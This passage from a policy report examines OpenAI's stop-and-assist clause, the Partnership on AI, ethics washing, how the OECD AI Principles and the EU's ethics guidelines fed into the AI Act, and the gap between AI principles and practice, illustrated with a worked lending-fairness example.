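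The trigger depends on OpenAI's own estimates, although the figure makes the promise look precise. Suppose OpenAI thinks a careful rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The clause appears to apply if OpenAI gives itself a 30% chance, but if it gives itself 65%, it can reply that the rival isn't about to succeed "before we do" and carry on. On this reading, two laboratories that each had a 60% chance would be in the kind of race that worried the drafters, and neither would have to stop. Even in the clearest case, OpenAI could point out that the Charter describes only what a typical trigger "might" be.

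People who run AI laboratories also tend to think they are ahead. Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by legal advocates who monitor the company. Managers who expect to reach AGI first will seldom conclude that they should stand aside for a competitor. To do so, they would also have to accept that the competitor was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and perhaps persuade competition authorities that an agreement to stop competing was lawful.

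OpenAI defined AGI more precisely in its dealings with Microsoft, where money depended on the definition, than in its Charter. Under their contract, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end when OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording over the years. The Charter's definition was too loose for the contract, and the two companies reportedly agreed that AGI would have arrived once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI. By April 2026 they had made their remaining payments independent of technical progress, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. The Charter has never given the public or rival laboratories a comparable threshold or an outside judge.

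### The current standing of the stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause, along with a cap on shareholder returns, as part of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. The restructuring of October 2025, which turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), removed the cap, but the clause remains.

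The offer to stop competing, however, is missing from the company's newer list. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The nearest passage says OpenAI expects "periods" when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a forecast, so OpenAI would not be breaking a promise if it proved wrong. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor.

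That goes too far, because OpenAI never withdrew the Charter. Altman's April post does not mention it. In a June policy agenda, the company described its work as guided by the five new principles (OpenAI, 2026), so it now has two lists and hasn't explained how they fit together. Altman's post also promised transparency about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. If the clause has lapsed, the company has broken that promise. If it hasn't, the company could remove the doubt by saying so.

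The restructuring connected the Charter to officials who can go to court, a connection it had lacked in 2018. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, both obtained commitments from OpenAI before they let the restructuring proceed. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new public benefit corporation (PBC) will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware's wording is a little stronger, since the attorney general there secured a commitment that the company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025).

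This falls well short of making the clause enforceable. The only clear duty in the California paragraph is to publish the Charter, which OpenAI does by leaving the page up. The memorandum requires the nonprofit parent to approve changes to the company's mission and give the attorney general 21 days' notice of them, but it has no such rule for changes to the Charter. It also refers to the Charter "as published" at a web address, which could mean the text of October 2025 or any later version OpenAI posts there. An attorney general who accused the company of ignoring the clause would still have to prove that a rival had met a condition that OpenAI defined and assesses itself. A rival or an employee couldn't sue under the memorandum, since its terms bind only the two parties.

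The same agreement has stronger provisions about safety. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally asked for delays twice, according to Not For Private Gain. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not the financial interests of stockholders. That could matter a great deal for the stop-and-assist clause. Stopping to help a rival would be ruinous for stockholders, but if the decision counted as a safety matter, the directors would have to ignore the losses. However, OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". The directors would not be very detached either, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, by the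 campaign page's count in October 2026.

Not For Private Gain confirmed in September 2026 that the clause was still in the posted Charter, but found that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it viewed the clause. It asked the company to state in its first annual report whether it remained committed to the clause and what it had done to prepare.

OpenAI's more recent statements approach the danger of a race differently from its Charter. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes their case for shared safety standards, which would let progress continue without putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage. Under this proposal every laboratory accepts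 the same limits and keeps competing, whereas the Charter asks one laboratory to give way. Shared limits are probably easier for a company to accept, but they need rivals or governments to agree, while OpenAI could have kept the Charter's promise largely on its own.

### The Partnership on AI

A promise shared by several firms ought to have an advantage over individual promises like Google's or OpenAI's. A company that refuses military work on its own may lose the contracts to its competitors. If all of them refuse, none loses ground to the others, and each has a reason to watch for cheating. The Partnership on AI could in principle have worked this way. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and universities and civil-society groups later joined.

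Its Tenets are too general to produce that effect. Members promise to protect privacy, to keep AI research robust and trustworthy, and to oppose uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. No tenet contains a date, a threshold or a type of product to avoid, so Microsoft would struggle to show that Amazon had broken one. When Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025, it did not obviously breach the Tenets, since they had never excluded weapons as such.

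Leaving was the main way a dissatisfied member could penalize the Partnership on AI. The digital-rights group Access Now left in October 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change its corporate members' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Its departure drew some publicity, but the companies remained members.

### The ethics-washing argument

Ethics washing means publishing ethical statements to improve an image or delay regulation, without changing conduct. Critics of the industry began to make the charge while the wave of principles was still rising. Hagendorff, in his comparison of prominent guidelines, argued that companies' guidelines suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough and that specific laws are unnecessary. The full argument has three premises:

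1. AI companies faced a real prospect of regulation.
2. Publishing principles cost them very little.
3. The principles led lawmakers to delay or soften the rules.

If all three are true, the companies benefited at the public's expense, whatever their motives. The stronger charge, that they intended this, would take internal documents or testimony to establish.

The AI industry as a whole faced regulation. By 2018 the European Union's new data-protection law had come into force, the European Commission had appointed its expert group on AI, and the G7 leaders had taken up the subject. Regulation is a weaker explanation for Google's AI Principles and the OpenAI Charter, both published that year. The documented pressure on Google came from its own staff, so an image problem explains the timing better than the threat of legislation. OpenAI was then a non-profit with no commercial product, and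 no regulator was threatening it.

There is much better evidence that organizations gave up little by adopting principles. Hardly any of the documents that Haas and Gießler assessed had practical enforcement mechanisms, so almost any author could break its principles without a formal penalty. Google deleted its most specific promises in a day. OpenAI's clause could require an enormous sacrifice, but writing it required none, because the clause would take effect only if a rival got close to AGI and OpenAI admitted it.

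Defenders of published principles can reply that publishing a promise makes it harder to break. Employees, journalists and regulators can cite it against the company, and everyone can see if the company withdraws it. The attorneys general, for example, could write the Charter into their agreements because OpenAI had published it seven years earlier.

A company that expects to be held to its commitments can write weaker ones. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI did this with its later safety commitments, when it complied with California law by writing a new framework that was narrower than its existing one.

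Google's revision is a good test of the reply, and it supports the part about visibility. Google changed its page on a Tuesday, and by Wednesday AFP, Bloomberg and the Washington Post had all reported it. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the American privacy group EPIC, recalled the protest over Maven and accused the company of breaking its promise. Critics could be this specific because they had the old text. Without it, a decision to accept weapons work might have become public only through a leaked contract.

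Google did little to help reporters document the change. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) relied on screenshots of the earlier page. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the blog post, which did not mention the abandoned promises, according to Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025). The withdrawal was visible because the promise was famous and reporters had kept copies. A small company might edit an obscure page without anyone noticing.

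The reply also requires that a company lose something when people see it abandon a promise, and the Google case is much less encouraging on this point. Nobody outside the company had the power to stop the change or fine Google for it. Because Google dropped the ban first, it could take on weapons work without breaking a current promise, and critics could accuse it only of changing its mind. Publishing the ban made it almost certain that people would notice the change but did little to increase what Google stood to lose.

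The comparison with 2018 also suggests that employees' willingness to resign counted for more than published principles. Protesters that year had no such principles to cite, but Google still gave up a contract. In 2025, Google kept its revision even though critics could cite an explicit text. This compares only one company at two moments, and much else had changed, including the politics of military AI and the strength of the competition. The published promise seems mainly to have given people a warning in 2025, which has some value because an engineer who doesn't want to work on weapons can leave before the first contract arrives.

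The charge of ethics washing depends most heavily on the premise that principles delayed regulation, which is also the hardest premise to establish. The European Union published ethics guidelines in 2019 and went on to pass the AI Act, a binding law. The guidelines may have delayed the Act by a year or two, or officials may have needed that time to work out what to regulate. The United States passed no comparable federal law, which fits the premise, but Congress also failed to pass a general privacy law over the same years, and it had been stuck on that since long before companies wrote AI principles.

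Many governments were reluctant to regulate AI anyway. Few of the government documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed proposed binding rules, which might reflect successful lobbying or caution about a technology that officials did not yet understand. Better evidence that companies' principles delayed regulation would be a minister or committee citing them as a reason to wait, or a bill that lost support after companies published them.

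## The OECD AI Principles as a basis for law

Unlike companies, which can only promise to keep their principles, governments can write theirs into law. The OECD AI Principles are a good case for studying how principles can become a basis for law, because dozens of governments adopted the same wording in 2019 and some have since legislated on AI.

### How governments agreed on the text

In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group on AI. According to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group had more than 50 members from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final document into a draft and approved it in mid-March. On 22 May ministers adopted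 the draft as a formal Recommendation on behalf of the OECD's then 36 members, and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania also signed up. A month later in Osaka, G20 leaders welcomed a version that also had the support of China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members.

It is unclear whether any AI safety researchers took part. The OECD's account lists the experts by sector, and no sector corresponds to work on catastrophic risk. If any safety researchers did take part, they had little visible effect on the 2019 principles, which contained nothing about superintelligence or existential risk.

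The Recommendation has two halves. The first contains five principles for "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals who play an active part in building, deploying or running AI systems:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities.
2. Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. AI actors should respect these throughout a system's life and build in safeguards such as human oversight.
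3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should be able to challenge its output.
4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk, even under foreseeable misuse.
5. Accountability. AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their roles.

In the second half, the OECD recommends that governments invest in AI research, foster the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, shape a policy environment that helps trustworthy AI reach the market, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally. Most of this is meant to promote the development and use of AI. Even the recommendation on regulation is that governments should review their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI".

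### How a text that binds nobody can gain force

The OECD issues Decisions, which bind its members, and Recommendations, which are soft law in the strict sense. It expects countries that adhere to a Recommendation to do their best to follow it, but no country can sue another for ignoring the AI principles. The text can still gain force in four steps:

1. Governments agree on what words mean. The Recommendation defines "AI system", "AI actors" and a few other terms, so officials from two countries can compare their rules without first arguing about what the rules cover.
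2. They report to one another. The OECD opened an online AI Policy Observatory in February 2020, and national officials report new policies to it twice a year. A country with an empty page looks idle beside its neighbours, although nothing else happens to it.
3. Officials copy the text into national documents. The OECD (2024) reported that Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the principles for their national AI strategies, and that Denmark and Ireland put them into guidelines for the public sector.
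4. Legislators put some of the wording into statutes and treaties. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which binds the states that ratify it, uses the OECD's definition of an AI system.

Earlier steps toward law make later ones easier. An official drafting a bill can use a definition that her government has already accepted, and companies that operate in several countries have a reason to support the bill. But governments can stop at any step. The United Kingdom based its 2023 regulatory principles on the OECD's and deliberately left them non-binding. Canada's government described its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as aligned with the OECD principles, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

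### One definition in two texts

The clearest example of the OECD's work shaping law is the definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act. The OECD revised its own definition on 8 November 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act, and the two final definitions are very similar.

| Element | OECD definition since November 2023 | AI Act definition (2024) |
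|---|---|---|
| What it is | A machine-based system | The same |
| Its objectives | Explicit or implicit | The same |
| What it does | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | The same |
| Examples of outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | The same |
| Autonomy | A separate sentence notes that systems vary | Part of the definition: the system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
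| Change after deployment | The same separate sentence notes that systems vary | Part of the definition, but optional: the system "may exhibit adaptiveness" |

The OECD counts the Act's definition as an adoption of its own, which is fair, though the influence ran both ways. The Act's phrase about varying levels of autonomy comes from the OECD's original 2019 definition. But the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act already listed "content" among the outputs, and the OECD added that word only in 2023, to make clear that its Recommendation covered generative AI. Most EU countries are OECD members, and the EU takes part in the organisation's work, so some of the same governments were negotiating both texts. The OECD may have served mainly as a place for European, American and Japanese governments to agree on the wording, rather than as its source.

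The small difference over autonomy matters in law. One housing office might use a program that rejects every applicant who earns more than €40,000, a rule that an official wrote. Another might use a model trained on past tenancies to predict who will pay the rent. The model is an AI system under both definitions because it infers. The program is not one under the Act, whose preamble excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people. The preamble also defines autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, which the program lacks.

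A third office might use software that chains together 400 hand-written rules and reaches conclusions that nobody who wrote them foresaw. Lawyers could argue for some time over whether this is an AI system, and under a binding law the answer would decide whether the office's supplier has legal duties. The OECD Recommendation imposes no legal duties either way, which is partly why governments could agree on its definition.

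### What the OECD's review measured

Five years after adopting the Recommendation, the OECD reviewed how far countries had carried it out. By January 2024 its observatory listed 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, including 850 from the EU and the 46 countries that had adhered by then. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries worldwide had one in 2017. For each of the five principles and five recommendations, the reviewers used the same words, "evidence indicates progress".

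These numbers show that governments have been active on AI, but they don't show that the principles caused this activity. Some of the review's examples predate the principles, which ministers adopted in May 2019. Under transparency, the review cites a 2016 French law on algorithms in government. Under the recommendation on infrastructure and data, it cites an Estonian language-technology programme that began in 2018.

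The counting is also very loose. A statute, a research grant and a consultation exercise each count as one initiative. An initiative can count under several headings, so the rough totals the review gives for four of the ten headings (300, 290, 400 and 200) add up to more than the whole database. For safety, the review gives examples instead of a total, including a Turkish data dictionary and several countries' laws on self-driving cars.

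Adherents and the EU reported about 18 initiatives each, compared with about seven each for the other 23 jurisdictions, but this gap doesn't show that the Principles led to more AI policy. Adherents are mostly rich countries with large civil services, which would have produced more AI policy anyway, and they have more reason to report it to the OECD. A better test would follow similar countries that adhered at different times and measure something other than reported initiatives, such as how often public bodies withdrew a faulty system. The review contains no such test.

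Its questionnaire to governments is more informative, although few governments may have answered (the charts on opportunities and risks rest on 17 and seven responses). Most respondents thought that adhering to the principles had helped, mainly by giving them a common starting point for policy. The main difficulty they reported was turning general principles into practical measures. Several wanted technical standards and certification, and several doubted that the principles could deal with AI's risks without regulation. The principles seem to have been much more useful to officials writing policies than to anyone who had to put the principles into practice.

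### The 2024 revision

On 3 May 2024 ministers revised the principles. The changes that bear on safety are modest but real:

- Safeguards should now also cover misuse, whether intentional or not, and uses outside a system's intended purpose.
- If a system risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour", people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission it.
- The duty to manage risks systematically moved from the safety principle to accountability, and it now includes cooperation with suppliers and users.

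The clause on overriding AI systems is the nearest the OECD has come to the AI safety community's main concern. When the OECD proposed it, it cited discussions of humans losing control of AI at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The adopted clause doesn't mention loss of control, and it applies equally well to ordinary failures, such as a chatbot insulting customers. *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the OECD's website, described the principles as dealing with tangible risks such as cybersecurity and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The safety community's concern reached the text five years after the principles were first adopted, in wording that doesn't commit anyone to sharing it. It got there because governments had begun to discuss it elsewhere, so this is poor evidence that principles prepare governments to take up new concerns.

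The OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents at the time of the revision, including the EU for the first time, and its overview page still gives 47.

### The European Union's expert group and its red lines

The EU wrote its own principles at the same time. The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, whose 52 members published their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, six weeks before the OECD ministers met. The guidelines set out seven requirements for AI systems: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

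Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, publicly described what the experts had removed. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, gives the fullest version, based on interviews with several members. The group had commissioned Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops they proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed for the term to be removed. The final guidelines contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and they describe the four uses as "concerns".

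Metzinger had lost an argument and was angry about it, so his account needs support. He did not invent the complaint after publication, because he had already said on 19 March, in his slides for a talk at the European Parliament (Metzinger 2019, in *AI at the service of society*), that no non-negotiable red lines remained. Ursula Pachl, who sat on the group for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that the head of the industry association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, had made sure the term disappeared. Companies and their associations held 26 of the 52 seats, which is enough to block a consensus but not to dictate one. One of the two people who drafted the red lines worked for a company.

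The industry explanation fits a second deletion much less well. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including systems that become so intelligent that they escape human control. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who has written about existential risk, mentions in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he worked with Metzinger on text that was cut. The AI safety community also had a member in the group, Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. But Klöver and Fanta report that the academics Virginia Dignum, an AI ethicist, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. Only a footnote remains, in which some members call superintelligence a possible long-term risk and "many others consider this unrealistic". Even Metzinger thought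 such scenarios very unlikely, but he objected to ignoring them.

In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best text in the world on the subject. He accused industry of ethics washing and wanted binding rules that had gone through a full democratic process.

### What reached the AI Act

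Five years later the EU had binding rules, and much of what the group had deleted was in them.

| Proposed in 2018–2019 | The AI Act |
|---|---|
| No scoring of citizens | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages, by public bodies and companies alike |
| No automated identification by face | Bans live identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people; treats most other remote identification as high-risk |
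| No AI systems in disguise | Allows chatbots, but people must be told, unless it is obvious, that they are dealing with AI |
| No research on autonomous weapons | Exempts systems used solely for military purposes |
| A section on long-term risks | Requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks"; the preamble mentions problems of control |

It is uncertain how the red lines came to be in the Act. In a separate set of policy recommendations in June 2019, the same expert group called for a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale, so the idea had survived inside the group even though the guidelines left out red lines. Civil-liberties organisations were also campaigning against face recognition, and press coverage of China had made social scoring notorious. Any of these could have produced the bans without Metzinger's list. The provisions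 on general-purpose models came later, after ChatGPT had changed the politics of the subject. At most, one can conclude that leaving red lines out of the guidelines did not stop legislators from adopting some.

The influence of the seven requirements in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines is easier to trace. The EU AI Act's preamble names the guidelines and lists all seven requirements, describing them as non-binding. Several became legal duties for high-risk systems, under headings such as data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Environmental well-being remains mainly a topic for voluntary codes of conduct.

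Some members of the group did not expect this. When the Commission published its plans for regulation in a White Paper in February 2020, Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that it had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals. Their article in Tagesspiegel Background, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, called the group's few ethicists a fig leaf and noted that autonomous weapons had disappeared entirely. The part of the White Paper they liked most, a plan to assess risky systems before they go on sale, became a central part of the Act.

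### What a binding rule still needs

The OECD's clause on overriding AI systems shows how much a principle leaves for legislators to decide. It says that "mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves or risks causing "undue" harm. The clause doesn't assign this job to anyone, so the developer, the company that runs the system and the cloud provider could each assume that one of the others will do it. It also doesn't specify how much harm is "undue", how quickly the mechanisms must work, or who checks that they work.

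A binding version might read: "The developer of a model that can operate other computers shall demonstrate to the regulator, before release and every six months afterwards, that its staff can halt every running copy within ten minutes. A developer that fails shall suspend the model and may be fined up to 3% of its turnover." This made-up rule specifies who has the duty, which systems it covers, the test, the deadline, the supervisor and the penalty, and governments would dispute each one. Halting every copy within ten minutes may be impossible for a model that runs in thousands of data centres, and ten minutes may be far too long if the model is copying itself.

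The AI Act has most of these parts. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar, and regulators can fine a provider that doesn't. The Commission put the stop button into its proposal in April 2021, three years before the OECD added a clause on overriding AI to its principles.

The evidence that the OECD principles laid the groundwork for law is therefore strongest for vocabulary, since a binding regulation and a treaty use the OECD's definition in nearly the same words. The principles plausibly shaped national strategies too, as several governments acknowledge their influence, but those governments might have written similar strategies without them. The evidence is weak for legal duties, which match the EU's own guidelines more closely than the OECD's principles, at least at the level of headings.

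Leaving out the duties also made the OECD's text possible. Its experts first met in September 2018, and ministers adopted the text eight months later. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, although most of the governments involved had already endorsed the OECD principles. Much of that time was spent deciding who would carry the duties and which uses to ban.

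## The gap between principles and practice

The OECD principles left open who should do what, and legislators took years to decide. Developers working under principles alone have to settle these questions themselves, usually with a product deadline approaching. The principles-to-practice gap is the difference between what a principle document says and what developers do. The phrase covers three faults, and a bank that uses a model to decide on loans could run into each of them in turn.

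| Fault | How the bank runs into it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The principle is too vague to decide the case | The bank promises "fair" lending, and two engineers build different models, each fair by its own measure | Someone chooses a measure |
| Principles conflict with one another | To check for bias, the bank needs each applicant's ethnic group, but its privacy principle discourages collecting it | Someone decides which principle gives way, and how far |
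| Nobody enforces the principle | The bank chooses a measure, fails it, and carries on lending | Someone outside the bank checks, and can impose a cost |

Each of the three faults needs its own remedy. An inspector can't enforce "fairness" without knowing what it requires, and a bank that has defined fairness precisely can still ignore the definition. The complaint that principles don't work could refer to any of these faults, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

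### What "fair" lending could mean

Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In the first group 80% would repay a loan, and in the second 50% would. In each group, the bank's model approves 80% of the people who would repay, and 90% of the people it approves do repay. An engineer could present either figure as proof that the model treats the groups equally.

In the first group, the model approves 640 of the 800 people who would repay. They make up 90% of its approvals, so it approves about 711 people (640 ÷ 0.9), of whom about 71 will default.

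| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Would default | 200 | 500 |
| Repayers approved (80%) | 640 | 400 |
| All approvals (repayers approved ÷ 0.9) | 711 | 444 |
| Defaulters approved | 71 | 44 |
| Share of defaulters approved | 71 ÷ 200 = 36% | 44 ÷ 500 = 9% |

A person who would default is therefore four times as likely to get a loan if they belong to the first group. The general formula shows that the engineers did nothing wrong in building the model. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *s* the share of repayers whom the model approves, and *a* the share of approved people who repay. Then:

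share of defaulters approved = *s* × (1 − *a*)/*a* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The model has the same *s* and *a* for both groups, so the whole difference comes from the odds of repayment, *p*/(1 − *p*), which are 4 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 1 in the second. If the bank changes *s* and *a* but keeps them equal across the groups, the ratio of four remains. It disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate or the model never approves a defaulter.

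The bank could approve the same share of defaulters, 9%, in both groups. But if it also kept its approvals 90% reliable, it could approve only 160 of the first group's 800 repayers, or 20%, compared with 80% of repayers in the second group. Creditworthy people in the first group would have good reason to complain. Others might object that the original model approves 71% of all applicants in the first group and 44% in the second, and that only equal approval rates would be fair.

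It isn't obvious which group the original model favours. If defaulting does borrowers little harm, the first group's defaulters get a benefit that the second group's do not. If people lose their homes when they default, the model harms the first group more often. The principle "AI should be fair" does not settle which group is favoured or which equality matters.

So the example has two of the faults. The word "fairness" is too vague to determine which equality the bank should choose, and a definition would fix that. But the equalities also conflict mathematically, which no definition can change, so whichever one the bank picks, it has to give up another that some of its customers will call fairness.

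### The case for stating tensions openly

In January 2019, four researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence argued in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup et al., 2019) that the field should study conflicts between principles directly. They wanted to keep principles, which they thought useful for agreeing on priorities and as a basis for standards and regulation. But they questioned how much the agreement among so many lists meant, because the groups writing them might have read the same papers rather than reached the same values independently.

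"The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics" (2019) identifies three limits of principles: they are too general, they conflict in practice, and different groups interpret the same word differently. Almost anyone can endorse AI for "the benefit of humanity", because the phrase commits them to very little. A pledge not to develop autonomous weapons is specific enough to hold people to, but it applies to only one sector and many people reject it.

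Their example of a conflict comes from a committee of the British House of Lords, which declared it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out a program that diagnoses a disease more accurately than doctors but can't explain how. Some patients would gladly accept the unexplained diagnosis, but the committee's rule doesn't mention this tradeoff.

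Whittlestone and colleagues call any conflict between important values or goals a tension if it appears necessary to give up one to get the other. They gave four reasons for naming tensions openly:

1. It connects principles to cases. When DeepMind worked with the Royal Free Hospital in London, its aim of detecting acute kidney injury early conflicted with the privacy of patients' records. Similar conflicts arise elsewhere, so a solution in one hospital can inform rules for others.
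2. It brings out disagreements about values that a shared word conceals, such as how much weight different cultures put on privacy.
3. It shows researchers where a new technique could relieve the conflict.
4. It exposes ignorance, for example about how organisations actually use AI and what trade-offs the people affected would accept.

The third reason depends on whether a tension is a strict trade-off, in which more of one value always means less of the other, or a result of current technology. The lending example is partly each. As long as the groups repay at different rates and the model makes mistakes, the equalities can't all hold. But if the bank found better data and 99% of the applicants it approved repaid, it would approve about 3% of the first group's defaulters and 1% of the second's. The ratio would still be four, but the gap would shrink from 27 percentage points to about two,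 and few people would argue over it.

For strict trade-offs, Whittlestone and colleagues wanted a political process with extensive public engagement, because quantitative cost-benefit analysis can hide value judgements. For other trade-offs, they suggested research, and sometimes delaying a technology's deployment until the research is done. They recognised that people go without the technology's benefits during the delay.

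One objection is that a list of tensions can be as empty as a list of principles. The bank could replace "we are fair" with the more thoughtful-sounding "we balance accuracy against fairness" and change nothing else. Naming the tension helps only if the bank also publishes how it struck the balance, for example that it chose equal approval of repayers and accepted the 36% and 9%. Customers could then argue with the choice. Whittlestone and colleagues also say little about who should decide when public engagement ends in disagreement, although they expected some disagreements to be permanent.

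Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, object to thinking in trade-offs at all. They blame the gap on organisations that look for the best balance between value and responsibility, even though conditions keep changing and the balance is always out of date. This is a reasonable warning against settling such questions permanently. But their formal proof that the tension keeps growing adds little, because they assume an equation in which it can only rise.

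### Four differences between AI and medicine

Many AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics, which are to do good, to avoid harm, to respect autonomy, and to be just. Medicine has used principles with some success, so the resemblance made AI principles look promising. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the comparison should make people more pessimistic, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

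1. a common aim, and fiduciary duties (legal duties to put another person's interests first)
2. a long professional history that has produced norms of good conduct
3. proven methods of turning principles into practice
4. strong legal and professional accountability.

He concluded that principles may not have the success in AI that they have had in medicine.

Mittelstadt describes ethical decisions as cooperative in medicine but competitive in AI. Doctors and patients may disagree about treatment, but they both want the patient to get well. An AI developer's employer, its customers and the people its system is used to judge may want quite different things, and a company's duties are to its shareholders.

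One objection is that hospitals also have budgets and companies develop most new drugs. Mittelstadt replied that strict regulation of medical institutions keeps money from overriding patients' interests. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on regulation rather than shared aims. Judges also serve people with opposed interests, and ethical rules are still useful to them. The lack of a "patient" makes principles harder to apply in AI, but it doesn't make them pointless.

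**History and norms.** The American Medical Association first published its code in 1847 and has revised it ever since. Other important rules responded to atrocities, with the Nuremberg Code of 1947 following Nazi experiments on human beings and the Belmont Report of 1978 following abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared history. Software engineers have codes of ethics, but Mittelstadt found them short, theoretical and lacking in specific norms.

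Mittelstadt granted that medicine's norms did not prevent those atrocities, but replied that they at least give people a standard for recognising negligence. A harder objection is that he may have shown only that AI is young, since medicine also once had a short code and little experience with it. He answered that some obstacles won't go away with age. Developers may never see the people their systems harm, and large teams build systems that no single member fully understands, so it is hard to say who was at fault. But large teams also design aircraft, and regulators have written detailed standards for those.

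Doctors rarely reason directly from the principle "do good", because ethics committees, licensing boards and hospital policies have already turned it into rules and precedents. Mittelstadt pointed out that every step of this translation needs its own justification. For example, almost everyone agrees that lending should be fair, but a bank would still have to defend the rule "in each group, approve the same share of the applicants who would repay".

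Methods for building values into technology existed in 2019, but mostly in universities, and they mainly organise discussions. They can include an applicant from the second group in the discussion, but they can't certify that the finished model is fair. They also take time and money, which a company may not want to spend. Mittelstadt's claim was about the state of the field at the time, so better methods would weaken it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes how research on AI governance moved from principles to tools.

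**Accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose their licence and face a malpractice suit. Software engineers in most countries need no licence, so they can keep working even if a professional society expels them. Mittelstadt cited a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) which found that having a code has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation builds it into its culture and actively enforces it.

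Critics can reply that the law already applied to developers. Mittelstadt mentions data-protection law, and in many countries a lender that discriminates breaks the law whether or not it used AI. He also wrote that the approach based on principles could count as a success if a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users emerged from AI ethics. The AI Act, which Europe has since added, does not make developers fiduciaries. But it turned several requirements from the EU's 2019 guidelines into duties, which is at least a partial success by his test.

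The title of his paper claims very little, because hardly anyone thought that principles alone could guarantee ethical AI. His more ambitious claim is that principles will achieve less in AI than in medicine, but medicine is his only comparison. It has all four advantages, so its record can't show which of them matters. If enforcement matters most, as the meta-analysis suggests, governments could make up for much of the difference by passing laws, without waiting for developers to acquire a shared culture.

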